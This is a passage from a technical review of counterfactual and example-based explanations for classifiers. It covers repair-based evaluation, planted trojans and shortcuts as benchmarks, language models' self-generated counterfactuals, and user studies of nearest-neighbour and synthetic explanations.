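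### What it means if a flip carries over

Bender and colleagues hold that a flip that occurs with only one set of weights misleads the viewer, because it comes from a local accident and is little evidence of how the classifier behaves elsewhere. They consider a misleading explanation worse than none. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly argues that users can't trust adversarial changes, because these don't show which features would really have to change for a different decision.

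People who audit a particular model can answer that such a flip shows how that model behaves. A hospital uses one trained network, and if a faint smudge makes that network classify a scan as showing a tumour, the hospital has a problem even if a retrained copy wouldn't make the same change. Kelly and colleagues argue that an audit doesn't require clinically plausible images. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) cites earlier work that likewise puts faithfulness to the model's decisions ahead of plausibility.

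The toy classifier with a pocket of class B around (1.8, 1.8) illustrates both positions. A copy distilled from its outputs on the four training points would probably have no pocket, so it would not assign class B to a counterfactual at the pocket's edge. That counterfactual would mislead someone who took it to mean that lowering both measurements slightly usually gives B. But the classifier in use would still mislabel an object measuring (1.8, 1.8).

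The carry-over rate measures how typical a flip is of networks that behave alike on the training data. This is useful for learning what the network picked up from the data, but it is the wrong filter for an auditor, who risks discarding the most serious findings. Suppose somebody has tampered with a network so that a yellow sticker always produces the answer "healthy". A copy distilled on images without stickers would see no examples of this rule, so a counterfactual that reveals it would probably not carry over to the copy.

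The auditor still needs to know whether the prediction flips only for one unusual image. The auditor can check this without a second network by making small realistic changes to the counterfactual to see whether the new prediction holds, and by making the same edit in other images to see whether their predictions flip too. The sticker would pass both checks, but an adversarial pattern fitted to one photograph would probably fail the second.

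Carry-over doesn't guarantee a meaningful change either. For one portrait, the explorer made the classifier stop labelling it "smiling" by outlining the face in black, without changing the smile. In 2025, Bender and colleagues presented this as one of the strategies their method had revealed. In the 2026 follow-up, Bender, Kunz and colleagues were more critical of such images. They pointed out that a meaningless pattern can fool every network trained on the same data and would then pass the test. They included the masks and textures that the explorer paints on faces among such patterns.

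They also repeated the comparison. On the hair-colour classifier, the explorer produced a flip that carried over for 96.5% of the photographs, compared with 58.9% for DiDAE. However, repairing the classifier with the explorer's images removed only 23.4% of its errors, compared with 35.5% for DiDAE's. They conclude that repair should be checked first, because meaningless changes do not improve the classifier. DiDAE is their own newer method, and the explorer's figures come from a single run, so the ranking is less well supported than the objection.

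Repair also has weaknesses. Repair with DiME's images removed 9.3% of the errors on Square in the 2025 comparison and 69.1% in the new one, even though only 8% of its images there had a flip that carried over. Bender, Kunz and colleagues note that a few reasonable counterfactuals may be enough for a large improvement on simple data. The result also depends on the simulated user, who recognises shortcuts that a person might miss. They suggest a blinded study in which people judge unselected counterfactuals from every method.

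### Tests with planted flaws

Nobody knows in advance which features an ordinary classifier uses, so there is no known answer to check an explanation against. Planting a flaw in the classifier provides one. Stephen Casper and colleagues built a benchmark this way in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), planting twelve trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen answer whenever a trigger appears. The triggers in this study were patches, visual styles and ordinary objects. The benchmark measures whether synthesised images help people identify the trigger. In a preliminary test, tools that highlight influential pixels often missed the trigger, even on images that contained it.

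More recent tests plant shortcuts instead, such as the copyright tag and the water jets. Bender, Kunz and colleagues also made images that each contained several three-digit numbers from a set of a thousand. The class depended on whether 128 was present, and they chose the training images so that 713 usually appeared with it. DiDAE tried about a thousand directions and ranked the ones for 128 and 713 first and second. No other direction produced a verified flip. Repairing the classifier raised its accuracy from 74% to 87%.

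The result was less clear for photographs of crocodiles and lizards in which the surroundings indicated the class. The two highest-ranked edits changed the animal, and the next three changed the surroundings, for example by replacing rocks with grass behind the same lizard. DiDAE had found the shortcut, but repairing the classifier with the generated images raised its accuracy only from 57% to 64%.

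Success with a planted shortcut doesn't rule out the silent failure. The generator has usually been trained on images that show the planted feature, so it can draw that feature. Square is an extreme case because its images vary in only four ways: the brightness of the square, the brightness of the background, and the square's horizontal and vertical position. A trojan's trigger may be absent from all of the generator's training images, and a method restricted to realistic images is then unlikely to produce it. A harder test would plant a flaw in the classifier and train the generator only on images without it. The method should report that it found nothing, instead of returning a plausible change to some other feature.

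### Counterfactuals made without the classifier

A method can generate counterfactuals without using a classifier. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) generates medical counterfactuals from two collections of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours. An encoder turns each image into a code for StyleGAN2. Other networks split this code into a common part, for what the two collections share, and a salient part, for what sets one of them apart. The two parts add up to the original code.

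Training penalises the split if one network can predict from the common part which collection a scan came from, or if another can predict the salient part from the common part. After training, a simple test identified scans with tumours 58% of the time from the common part and 95% of the time from the salient part, compared with 50% for guessing. To add a tumour to a healthy scan, the method combines the scan's common part with the salient part of a scan that has a tumour. To remove a tumour, it does the reverse.

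He and Gori then ran a classifier on the finished images and compared the flip rates with those of methods that follow the classifier's gradient.

| Method | Uses the classifier to generate | Flip rate, adding tumours | Flip rate, removing tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Yes | 97.7% | 89.5% |
| DiME | Yes | 94.7% | 74.1% |
| FastDiME | Yes | 90.5% | 69.6% |
| He and Gori | No | 95.3% | 91.4% |

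Their images also resembled real scans most closely on a standard measure, and each took a quarter of a second to make, compared with almost five minutes for DiME. These are excellent counterfactuals by the usual criteria, but they would be identical if another classifier replaced this one, so they can't explain how one classifier differs from another.

For the toy data, such a method might turn the query into (0.65, 0.65), the average of the class B training points. The toy classifier puts this point in B, and so would a classifier that used only shape and one that used only brightness. The flip is valid for all three, so the picture contains no information about which classifier produced it.

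He and Gori regard independence from the classifier as an advantage, because guidance from a classifier can introduce its shortcuts into the image. This independence helps someone who wants to see how scans with and without tumours differ, but someone checking the classifier needs the counterfactual to reveal those shortcuts. Leaving the classifier out also doesn't reliably exclude shortcuts. If every malignant slide came from one hospital, the salient part would probably include that hospital's staining, and the counterfactual would change the staining whether or not the classifier used it. He and Gori acknowledge that their method cannot identify causes without further assumptions.

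In *Designing Counterfactual Generators using Deep Model Inversion* (2021), Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues searched for counterfactual images using a trained classifier, without training images or a ready-made generator. With only weak rules about what a realistic image looks like, the search changed irrelevant pixels, and the classifier still assigned the result to the target class. Stronger rules alone did not solve the problem. In one example, the search moved an image with missing pixels into the target class without filling the gap. It filled the gap after they added a term that penalises inputs on which the classifier is likely to be wrong.

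One way to judge counterfactuals is to train a new classifier on real images of one class and generated images of the other, then compare its accuracy on real images with the original classifier's. The images from He and Gori might do well on this test because they combine features of real scans. The test therefore shows whether generated images represent their class, but not whether they explain the original classifier.

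Counterfactuals made without the classifier are more useful as a control. If a method that follows the classifier adds the same tumour in the same place as one that ignores it, the image is no evidence that the classifier shaped the change. A stricter control keeps the query, generator and search settings fixed and replaces only the classifier, ideally with one known not to use the suspected feature. Joshi and colleagues did this with their two hair-colour networks. The gap of 26 percentage points between the networks' rates of gender change is better evidence of the shortcut than the higher rate (43%) alone, because the generator was the same for both.

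## Language models that write their own counterfactuals

A language model, a network that replies to text with text, can also serve as a classifier, for example by reading a patient's record and answering "high risk" or "low risk". Unlike with the image classifiers discussed so far, a user can then ask the model how the record would have to differ for the answer to be "low risk". The reply is a self-generated counterfactual. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135, whom a model classifies as being at high risk of heart disease. When a clinician asks what would change the prediction, the model replies that it would have predicted low risk if his blood pressure had been 110.

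The same model now classifies the record and writes the counterfactual, without any search for the decision boundary. Its reply is a prediction of its own behaviour and can be wrong. To check it, someone has to enter the record with a pressure of 110 in a new conversation and see whether the model answers "low risk".

### Editing text from outside

The older way to find counterfactuals for text uses an editing program that is separate from the classifier. The program replaces words that are likely to matter, for example changing "terrible" to "great" in a film review. It runs the classifier on each edited version until the answer changes.

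Searching for a counterfactual is difficult because there are so many possible edits. A review of 20 words with 50 possible substitutes for each has 1,000 one-word edits and 475,000 two-word edits. Search programs therefore concentrate on keywords or use a separate language model to suggest candidates. They may find no counterfactual, or only an odd sentence, but they report only edits that they have seen change the classification. A language model that writes its own counterfactual needs one reply instead of many classifications, but there is no guarantee that its edit changes the classification.

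### A test with a fully mapped boundary

We can easily check whether a counterfactual is valid, but it is hard to tell whether a closer one exists because nobody can try every possible text. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by turning the rows of small tables into short descriptions of a person or a house, each followed by a question with two possible answers. They asked each model about every combination of values, and so mapped its complete decision boundary.

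| Data | Features | Combinations | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Age, education | 1,920 | Does this person earn more than $50,000 a year? |
| House prices | Area, bedrooms, bathrooms, floors | 1,600 | Does this house cost more than $1.5 million? |
| Heart disease | Age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol | 1,936 | Does this patient have heart disease? |

It doesn't matter whether the models answer these questions correctly, since the test is whether they can predict their own answers.

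The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1 (32B and 70B), Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. The DeepSeek models and o3 are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. For every row, the researchers asked the model to revise the data so that it would give the other answer. In a separate request, they asked for the smallest revision that would do so and explained how to measure its size.

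The measure is Gower's distance. It divides the change in each feature by that feature's full range and averages the results, so that 0 means no change and 1 means the whole span of the data. The excess distance is the amount by which a counterfactual overshoots:

excess distance = d(query, model's counterfactual) − d(query, nearest valid counterfactual)

Mayne and colleagues average it over the valid counterfactuals only. Validity, as a percentage, is their name for the flip rate.

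In their illustration, a model predicts an income below $50,000 for a 65-year-old who left school after the sixth grade. Its first counterfactual is a 35-year-old with a bachelor's degree. Age changes by 30 of a possible 79 years and education by 12 of 23 steps, so the distance is 0.45. If the nearest valid counterfactual is a 65-year-old with an associate's degree, at a distance of 0.24, the excess distance is 0.21. When asked for the smallest change, the model offers a 55-year-old with the same schooling, who is only 0.06 away but gets the same prediction.

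The full results show the same pattern. The table gives averages over the seven models.

| Data | Request | Flip rate | Excess distance | Found the nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Any change | 97% | 0.13 | 8.5% |
| Income | Smallest change | 36% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | Any change | 96% | 0.36 | 0.0% |
| House prices | Smallest change | 20% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | Any change | 98% | 0.36 | 0.1% |
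| Heart disease | Smallest change | 27% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

Across all three datasets, the models found the nearest counterfactual 2.9% of the time with the free request and 14.9% of the time with the request for the smallest change. More capable models were not clearly better. With the free request, all of o3's counterfactuals were valid, but they overshot by 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. When o3 was asked for the smallest change, its overshoot fell to about 0.02 or less, but only 50%, 40% and 32% of its counterfactuals on those datasets were valid.

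The large overshoots occurred partly because the models tended to choose extreme values. When o3 had to make a house cost more than $1.5 million, it returned the largest house in the data 46% of the time, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. Such an answer is closer to a prototype than to a counterfactual, because it shows what the model classifies as an expensive house but not which feature kept the original house below the threshold.

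The small excess distances in the second condition are less impressive than they look because they are measured only on valid counterfactuals, and a tiny edit is valid only if the query was already near the boundary. A program that made a tiny change in the right direction to every query, without using the boundary's location, would also rarely succeed and would overshoot very little when it did.

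The trade-off persisted when the researchers made the models' replies more random. For Llama 3.3 70B, it also persisted when they reworded each request in twenty ways and when they measured distance in three other ways.

### Why the models fail

Mayne and colleagues tested three possible causes.

**An unstable boundary.** A language model may answer the same question differently at different times, so it may have no fixed boundary to describe. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper, raises this objection to tests of self-explanations in general. Mayne and colleagues tested for such instability by putting the income question to Llama 3.3 70B in 50 different wordings. Its answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the invalid counterfactuals remained invalid under all 50 wordings. Instability therefore explains few of this model's failures on the income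 data, but they did not repeat the check on the other models.

A model that can't compute Gower's distance can't tell which of two changes is smaller. The researchers gave each model a house and four alternatives, and asked which was closest. The models without written reasoning were right 58% to 72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so trouble with distances may partly explain why they did poorly on the main task. The three reasoning models also did poorly on that task, although they scored between 98% and 100% on this test.

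The researchers read 30 of the 70B DeepSeek model's written reasoning traces on house prices. The model did not explicitly try to predict its own answer to the revised question in any of them. It relied on general knowledge, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price, and often referred to the decision boundary of some other model that it could not examine.

They then instructed this model to propose a revision, predict its own answer to it, move closer to the original if the answer would change and farther away if not, and try at least five revisions. The flip rate rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033.

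One trace shows how the plan can go wrong. The house had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and three floors, and the model had to bring its price below $1.5 million. The model identified removing 500 square feet as the smallest change available. It concluded that this would probably be enough because area matters a great deal, although the house would still have been one of the largest in the data.

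The plan resembles bisection, but it uses the language model's predictions instead of the classifier's outputs, so wrong predictions send the search in the wrong direction.

Poor self-prediction is the most plausible of the three causes, at least for the reasoning models, but the direct evidence is limited. It comes from one model on one dataset, and it relies on written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reaches its answer. The researchers also did not measure how often the self-predictions were right. They suggest that training causes the poor self-prediction, because it rewards models for knowledge of the outside world but never for predicting what they would answer in a separate conversation.

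### Studies with ordinary text

Two other studies from 2025 measured flip rates on a wider range of tasks, for which the nearest counterfactual was not known. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven models on six datasets, which included decisions about loans and medical treatment, film reviews and school mathematics. Depending on the model, between 42% and 99% of the counterfactuals were valid on film reviews, compared with 0% to 13% on mathematics problems.

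One of these problems concerned the weight of a box of sweets, and Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16 pounds. The researchers asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed one quantity from two pounds to three, which makes the correct answer 22. Given the revised problem separately, it answered 26. Such failures combine poor self-prediction with poor arithmetic, and editing a problem to reach a particular number is harder than editing an input to switch between two classes.

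The study also shows why the check needs a new conversation. When the original exchange stayed in the context, the flip rate on mathematics rose from 0% to 86% for one model and from 6% to 85% for another. The models had just read the target number, so they may have repeated it. On the decision scenarios, however, keeping the exchange in the context lowered the rate for Llama 3.3 70B from 90% to 77%.

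The effect of model size is less clear. In the first version of the paper, Dehghanighobadi and colleagues write that smaller models tended to produce valid counterfactuals more often. But in their table for the plain request, the larger model of the pair did so more often in 12 of 18 comparisons.

In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks and also found that self-generated counterfactuals often fail to change the answer. To address this, they had the model write many varied candidates, ran it on each one and kept those that changed its answer. They also give a formula to estimate how many tries this takes. For example, if each try has an independent 20% chance of success, eleven tries give a better than 90% chance of at least one valid counterfactual. On average, the method was 16 times faster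 than SHAP, a popular technique that estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an answer.

This returns to the older method, except that the model generates the candidates. The model no longer needs accurate information about its own decision boundary, because the check supplies it. The check does not ensure that the edits are small, but a user can keep the valid candidate closest to the original.

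### Later models

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of Mayne and colleagues' boundary test on models released that year. The closest later study, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), covers ten older models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models classified film reviews and judged whether one sentence follows from another. The flip rate rose with model size, from 4–51% for the smallest models to 87–94% for the largest.

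These rates don't necessarily contradict the earlier result, even though the requests here also asked for minimal changes. Nobody knows the nearest counterfactual for a film review, so the study could measure only how much of the text had changed, not how far the edit overshot. One of its sample edits replaces every criticism with praise, much like returning the largest house: a film that was "dull, predictable, and failed to engage" becomes one that was "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising".

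Such an edit doesn't require self-knowledge either. Any competent writer can turn a hostile review into a favourable one, and almost any classifier of reviews would then change its prediction. The flip is real, but we learn little about this particular model from it, as with the brain scans that He and Gori generated without a classifier. A useful control would be to have a different model write the counterfactuals and compare the flip rates.

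Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models first list the words behind their answer and then change only those words. These edits overlapped more with the words that human annotators had marked as evidence. But averaged over all models and both tasks, 63% of these edits changed the answer, compared with 62% for the plain request.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar control to free-text explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question on a topic such as a patient, an employee or a moral dilemma, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The explanations removed 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. A model's own explanation helped slightly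 more than one from a model of another family that had given the same answer, which suggests some self-knowledge.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the sexes were reversed.

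These findings are compatible with the boundary test, because a model may be able to name features that influence its answers without being able to predict how far those features must change before the answer changes.

Researchers have also begun to train models to predict their own answers. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains them to state how their answer would change if part of the input were missing. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trains a model to predict whether a given change would alter its answer, but points out that one could simply make the change and run the model.

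*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactuals to test how models explain their answers to questions about photographs. The model explains its answer, a separate image editor alters something the explanation mentions, and the model answers the question again. One model cited a racket's strings. After the editor replaced them with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still mentioned the strings. A model may keep its answer if other evidence in the picture supports it, but it should not cite something that is no longer there. Across six models, the answer and explanation both fitted the edited image between 44% and 60% of the time. A separate language model did the scoring, and replacing it with a different one lowered the best model's result from 60% to 54%.

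## What people learn from generated and retrieved examples

An example can reflect a classifier accurately and still give a viewer the wrong idea of it. To find out what people learn from examples, researchers have set them three kinds of task:

1. Predict which class the classifier will give an input.
2. Judge whether the class it has given is right.
3. Find a flaw in the classifier, such as a shortcut.

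Someone can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the others. Suppose again that the true members of the toy class A are the objects with a shape value above 1. A viewer who believes that the classifier relies on shape alone will correctly predict its answers for the query and all four training points without noticing the shortcut. A second viewer who has discovered that the background matters, but not how much, has found the flaw but cannot predict that the classifier puts (2, 0.9) in A and (2, 0.5) in B. A viewer who can recognise the objects can judge an answer without knowing anything about the classifier. They can see from its shape that (2, 0.5) is an A, so the answer B is wrong.

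Many studies instead ask people what they think of an explanation. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), for instance, had 167 participants rate counterfactuals for tabular data on qualities such as how satisfying they were. Such ratings matter for product design, but someone who finds an explanation satisfying may still be unable to do any of the three tasks.

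### Predicting the classifier's answer

In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues set the first task for 149 people recruited online. The classifier labelled photographs as about baseball or about something else, mostly other sports. Participants went through three blocks of 20 photographs. For each photograph, they said whether it was about baseball, predicted the classifier's answer and then saw that answer. In the second and third blocks, one group also saw the photograph's four nearest neighbours, which the researchers found on a two-dimensional map of the embeddings that the classifier works from.

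| Block | Correct predictions out of 20, without neighbours | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| First (nobody saw neighbours) | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Second | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Third | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The difference in the last block is much too large to be due to chance, but the scores are modest. The classifier was right about 14 of the 20 photographs in every block, so anyone who always predicted the true class would have scored 14. Seeing the neighbours raised people's scores to roughly that level.

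People who saw neighbours did better when most of the four belonged to the class the classifier chose, and worse when few did. They seem to have guessed the class that most of the neighbours belonged to. That guess is wrong whenever the classifier chooses the other class, and the researchers had deliberately included many photographs whose neighbours came from the class it did not choose.

The neighbours also made people's own answers about what the photographs showed less accurate. Before seeing any neighbours, this group recognised 98.9% of the photographs. With neighbours, they recognised 92.4% in the second block and 93.4% in the third, while the other group stayed at about 98%. One photograph was recognised by only 56% of those who saw it with neighbours, compared with 99% of those who saw it alone. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that the neighbours changed how people perceived the photograph.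 Some participants may also have mixed up the two questions and given the answer they expected from the classifier. In either case, people who are supposed to catch the classifier's mistakes become less reliable.

*Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) helps people allow for the differences between a neighbour and the query when a model estimates house prices. The method is based on how estate agents work, starting from the price of a similar house and adjusting it for each difference. It takes a real house and changes one attribute at a time until it matches the query house, showing how the model's estimate changes at each step. The intermediate houses are counterfactuals, so the user sees a real example connected to the query by generated ones.

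In their user studies, people who saw these steps were more accurate than people who saw the real houses alone or saw each real house with a simple linear adjustment. This is evidence for combining the two kinds of example, but it comes from tables of named attributes, which are easier to change one at a time than the properties of a photograph.

### Judging whether the answer is right

The second task is the most common in studies of image classifiers. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave it to 320 lay participants. About half judged photographs of everyday things, and the rest judged photographs of dogs. For each photograph, participants saw the network's label and confidence and decided whether the label was right. Most groups also saw one aid. Some saw a heat map highlighting the pixels that mattered most, and others saw the three training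 images from the predicted class whose embeddings were closest to the photograph's.

| Aid shown besides the confidence | Correct judgements, everyday things | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heat map (GradCAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heat map (extremal perturbation) | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

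For everyday things, people who saw neighbours did significantly better than people who saw GradCAM or the heat map that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier. In a separate test with 11 experts, neighbours were also more useful than GradCAM. For dogs, the result was reversed, and people who saw neighbours did significantly worse than people who saw only the classifier's confidence.

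The dog scores are worse than they look, because a participant who rejected every label would have been right about 67% of the time. The network had misclassified two thirds of the photographs, half of these because of an adversarial change. Participants probably did poorly because all three neighbours came from the predicted breed. If the network mistakes one terrier for another, the viewer sees three dogs that look much like the query and cannot see that another breed fits better.

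These percentages also depend heavily on the mix of photographs. When the researchers left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often they occur in the full collection, the confidence-only score for everyday things rose from 72% to 85%.

The benefit for everyday things did not reappear in the group's next study. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) tested 709 people, about 60 for each kind of explanation and collection of photographs. Participants who saw an ordinary network's answers without any explanation judged 81.6% of them correctly. Those who saw a nearest-neighbour classifier's answers, along with up to five of the neighbours used to produce each one, judged 75.8% correctly. The two sets of participants judged different classifiers on different photographs, and some mistakes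 are easier to spot than others, so the study does not strictly repeat the earlier test. Even so, the 2021 advantage is less secure than it seemed.

On photographs of birds, people without an explanation and people shown neighbours had almost the same overall score (65.5% and 64.8%), but those shown neighbours rejected fewer of the wrong answers (33.2%, compared with 41.2%). A third group saw neighbours chosen by comparing small patches of the images, with boxes around the five best-matching patches. This group rejected 53.5% of the wrong answers, but also accepted fewer of the right ones (86.0%, compared with 89.9% for people without an explanation).

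### Neighbours from several classes

If people accept mistakes because they see only one class, showing them other classes may help. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, retrieve the nearest training image from each of the classifier's most probable classes. In their study, 33 people saw five neighbours from the top class, and 27 saw one from each of the top five. Each person judged 30 bird photographs from a set in which the classifier was wrong half the time.

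| Neighbours shown | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the top class | 91.0% | 22.3% | 54.6% |
| One from each of the top five classes | 79.8% | 49.3% | 64.6% |

Acceptance of wrong answers fell by 27 percentage points and acceptance of right ones by only 11, so people became better at telling them apart. Part of this effect could be general suspicion, because seeing four other species gives people more reason to doubt any answer, but suspicion alone would have lowered both by about the same amount.

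It is less clear whether they would make better decisions in practice. The classifier was right about 88.6% of the test photographs, but only 50% of those in the study. If people accepted and rejected answers at the same rates with the test set's mix of right and wrong answers, those who saw only the top class would be right about 83% of the time, and those who saw five classes about 76%. Accepting every answer would be right 88.6% of the time. The varied neighbours are therefore worth showing when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, or when the classifier often fails on the photographs in question. The study had no group without neighbours, so it doesn't show whether seeing five classes is better than seeing no examples.

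### Neighbours that make mistakes look better

In a series of experiments on handwritten digits, a group in Dublin asked people to rate their agreement that a network's answer was correct, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In the first experiment, by Kenny, Quinn and Keane, people rated the network's mistakes as more correct when they saw the nearest neighbours of the misread image. In a typical case, the network read a 6 as a 0, perhaps because similar training images had the wrong label.

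*Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020) repeated the result in two experiments with 349 people. Half of them saw the three nearest neighbours found by the twin-systems method, and the others saw three unrelated digits. People who saw the neighbours rated mistakes higher on average, at 1.82 compared with 1.62 in one experiment and 1.40 compared with 1.24 in the other. Ratings of right answers did not differ between the groups.

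The effect is reliable but small, and people still recognised the mistakes as mistakes. This effect may not be an error on their part, since a participant might reasonably disagree a little less strongly with a mistake that comes from bad data. The neighbours also had no reliable influence on how much people trusted the system as a whole. Trust was clearly lower, however, among people who saw the network get 30% or 60% of the digits wrong than among those who saw it get 3% wrong.

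Everyone in these experiments could read the digits. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) therefore compared familiar digits with those of Kannada, an Indian script that their 96 English-speaking participants were unlikely to know. Before each part, participants saw a typical image of every digit with its name. They then judged 12 right and 9 wrong answers from the classifier in each script, each shown with three neighbours.

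Excluding undecided ratings, people identified 77% of the mistakes on familiar digits but only 43% of those on Kannada digits. The average rating for mistakes on Kannada digits was 3.15, close to the middle of the scale, which suggests that people were largely guessing. Yet they rated the neighbours shown with these mistakes 3.71 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, slightly higher than those shown with mistakes on familiar digits.

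Ford and Keane conclude that the neighbours did not help people recognise mistakes in the unfamiliar script. Their design cannot establish this, because nobody judged the digits without neighbours. The experiment does show that neighbours don't make up for a lack of knowledge. Someone who doesn't know how much a Kannada 3 can vary cannot tell whether a similar-looking neighbour is another 3 or a different digit. The same difficulty could explain the results for dogs and birds, and it matters for medicine, where a layperson would see a scan beside other scans.

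### Synthetic images against real ones

The most careful experiments on synthetic images concern single units inside a network. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether images made by activation maximisation help people predict what a unit in GoogLeNet responds to. Participants saw reference images for the unit, which were either synthetic or photographs from a large collection. They then had to pick which of two photographs strongly activated the unit.

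In the main experiment, with ten participants, people were right 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people gave the same ranking, with 65% correct answers for a single synthetic image and 73% for a single photograph. Experts did no better than laypeople, and units that researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

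The task may favour photographs, because the references and the correct answer were both photographs that activate the unit strongly. A participant could succeed by noticing that they looked alike, without working out which feature mattered. Advocates of synthetic images claim that synthetic images isolate this feature.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tests this claim. The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit and hid a different part of each behind a grey or coloured square. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. Both copies came from the same photograph, so overall resemblance to the references was little help. The 323 participants, recruited online, each saw only one kind of reference.

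Without reference images, people were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they guessed that hiding the main object would matter most. Synthetic images raised this to between 67% and 68%. Photographs, a mixture of both, and photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important area all gave between 66% and 67%. Synthetic images therefore had no detectable advantage on the task that should suit them best, and photographs lost the lead they had in the earlier experiment. When the researchers repeated that earlier experiment online with some of the original units, photographs again helped people more than synthetic images did.

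*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) extended these tests to vision models that differed in size, training data, architecture and training method, and found that none of these differences made single units easier for people to understand.

In all of these experiments, people judged what activates a single unit. None of the experiments tested class boundaries, so they don't show whether a counterfactual or a boundary sample helps people more than a nearest unlike neighbour. Borowski's and Zimmermann's groups also made their synthetic images without a trained generator. A generator could make the images easier to read, but photographs are already easy to read and did no better on the second task, so readability was not the only problem.

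*ProDG* (2026) uses generated prototypes of object parts to explain a classifier. In its user study, people saw a photograph and two sets of prototypes, one for the classes that the photograph activated most strongly and one for randomly chosen classes. For photographs of everyday things, they picked the better match significantly more often than chance, which shows that the prototypes resemble the right objects. But participants could do equally well if they saw ordinary pictures of the classes instead of prototypes, so the result is little evidence of what they learned about the classifier.

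### Finding a flaw

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, make a similar criticism of earlier studies. If people can recognise the smile in a series of generated faces, the explanation is readable, but they may have learned nothing about the model. StylEx's user study has this limitation. Sixt and colleagues instead asked people to find out which features a classifier uses.

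The study used images of two imaginary animals made of blocks, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. Within a narrow range of leg positions, the legs don't show which animal it is. In that range, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour gave the classifier extra information. The shape of the blocks also correlated with the class, but only where the legs already identified the animal. The background and the bend of the body were unrelated to the class.

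Because they could redraw any animal with a single feature changed, the researchers knew what their trained classifier relied on.

| Feature changed | Answers that flipped | Share of the change in score that a straight line explains |
|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 93% |
| Colour | 7.1% | 75% |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 31% |
| Background | 2.6% | 1% |
| Bend of the body | 3.6% | 0% |

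The last column is needed to identify the shortcuts. Bending the body flipped nearly as many answers as changing the shape of the blocks, but in no consistent direction. A viewer who saw one counterfactual with a differently bent body could easily mistake a single flip for a consistent pattern.

The counterfactuals in this study avoid the usual worry about the generator. The classifier is an invertible network, a kind of flow model, which turns an image x into a list of features z and can turn any such list back into an image. Its last step is a linear score, w·z + b. To make a counterfactual, one moves the features along the weights and runs the network backwards:

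z′ = z + α · w, which changes the score by α · ‖w‖²

No second model contributes to the picture, so anything that changes in it comes from the classifier itself.

The researchers wanted the simplest possible explanation as a baseline, so they arranged 50 images in a grid of five columns by the classifier's score, from "very certain" for Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" for Stretchy. This requires no generator and no search for neighbours. In a preliminary study, 50 people struggled to find both planted biases using the grid, which left room for improvement. In the main study, 240 people saw either this grid, a grid of counterfactuals or a set of automatically discovered concepts, and rated each feature as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier.

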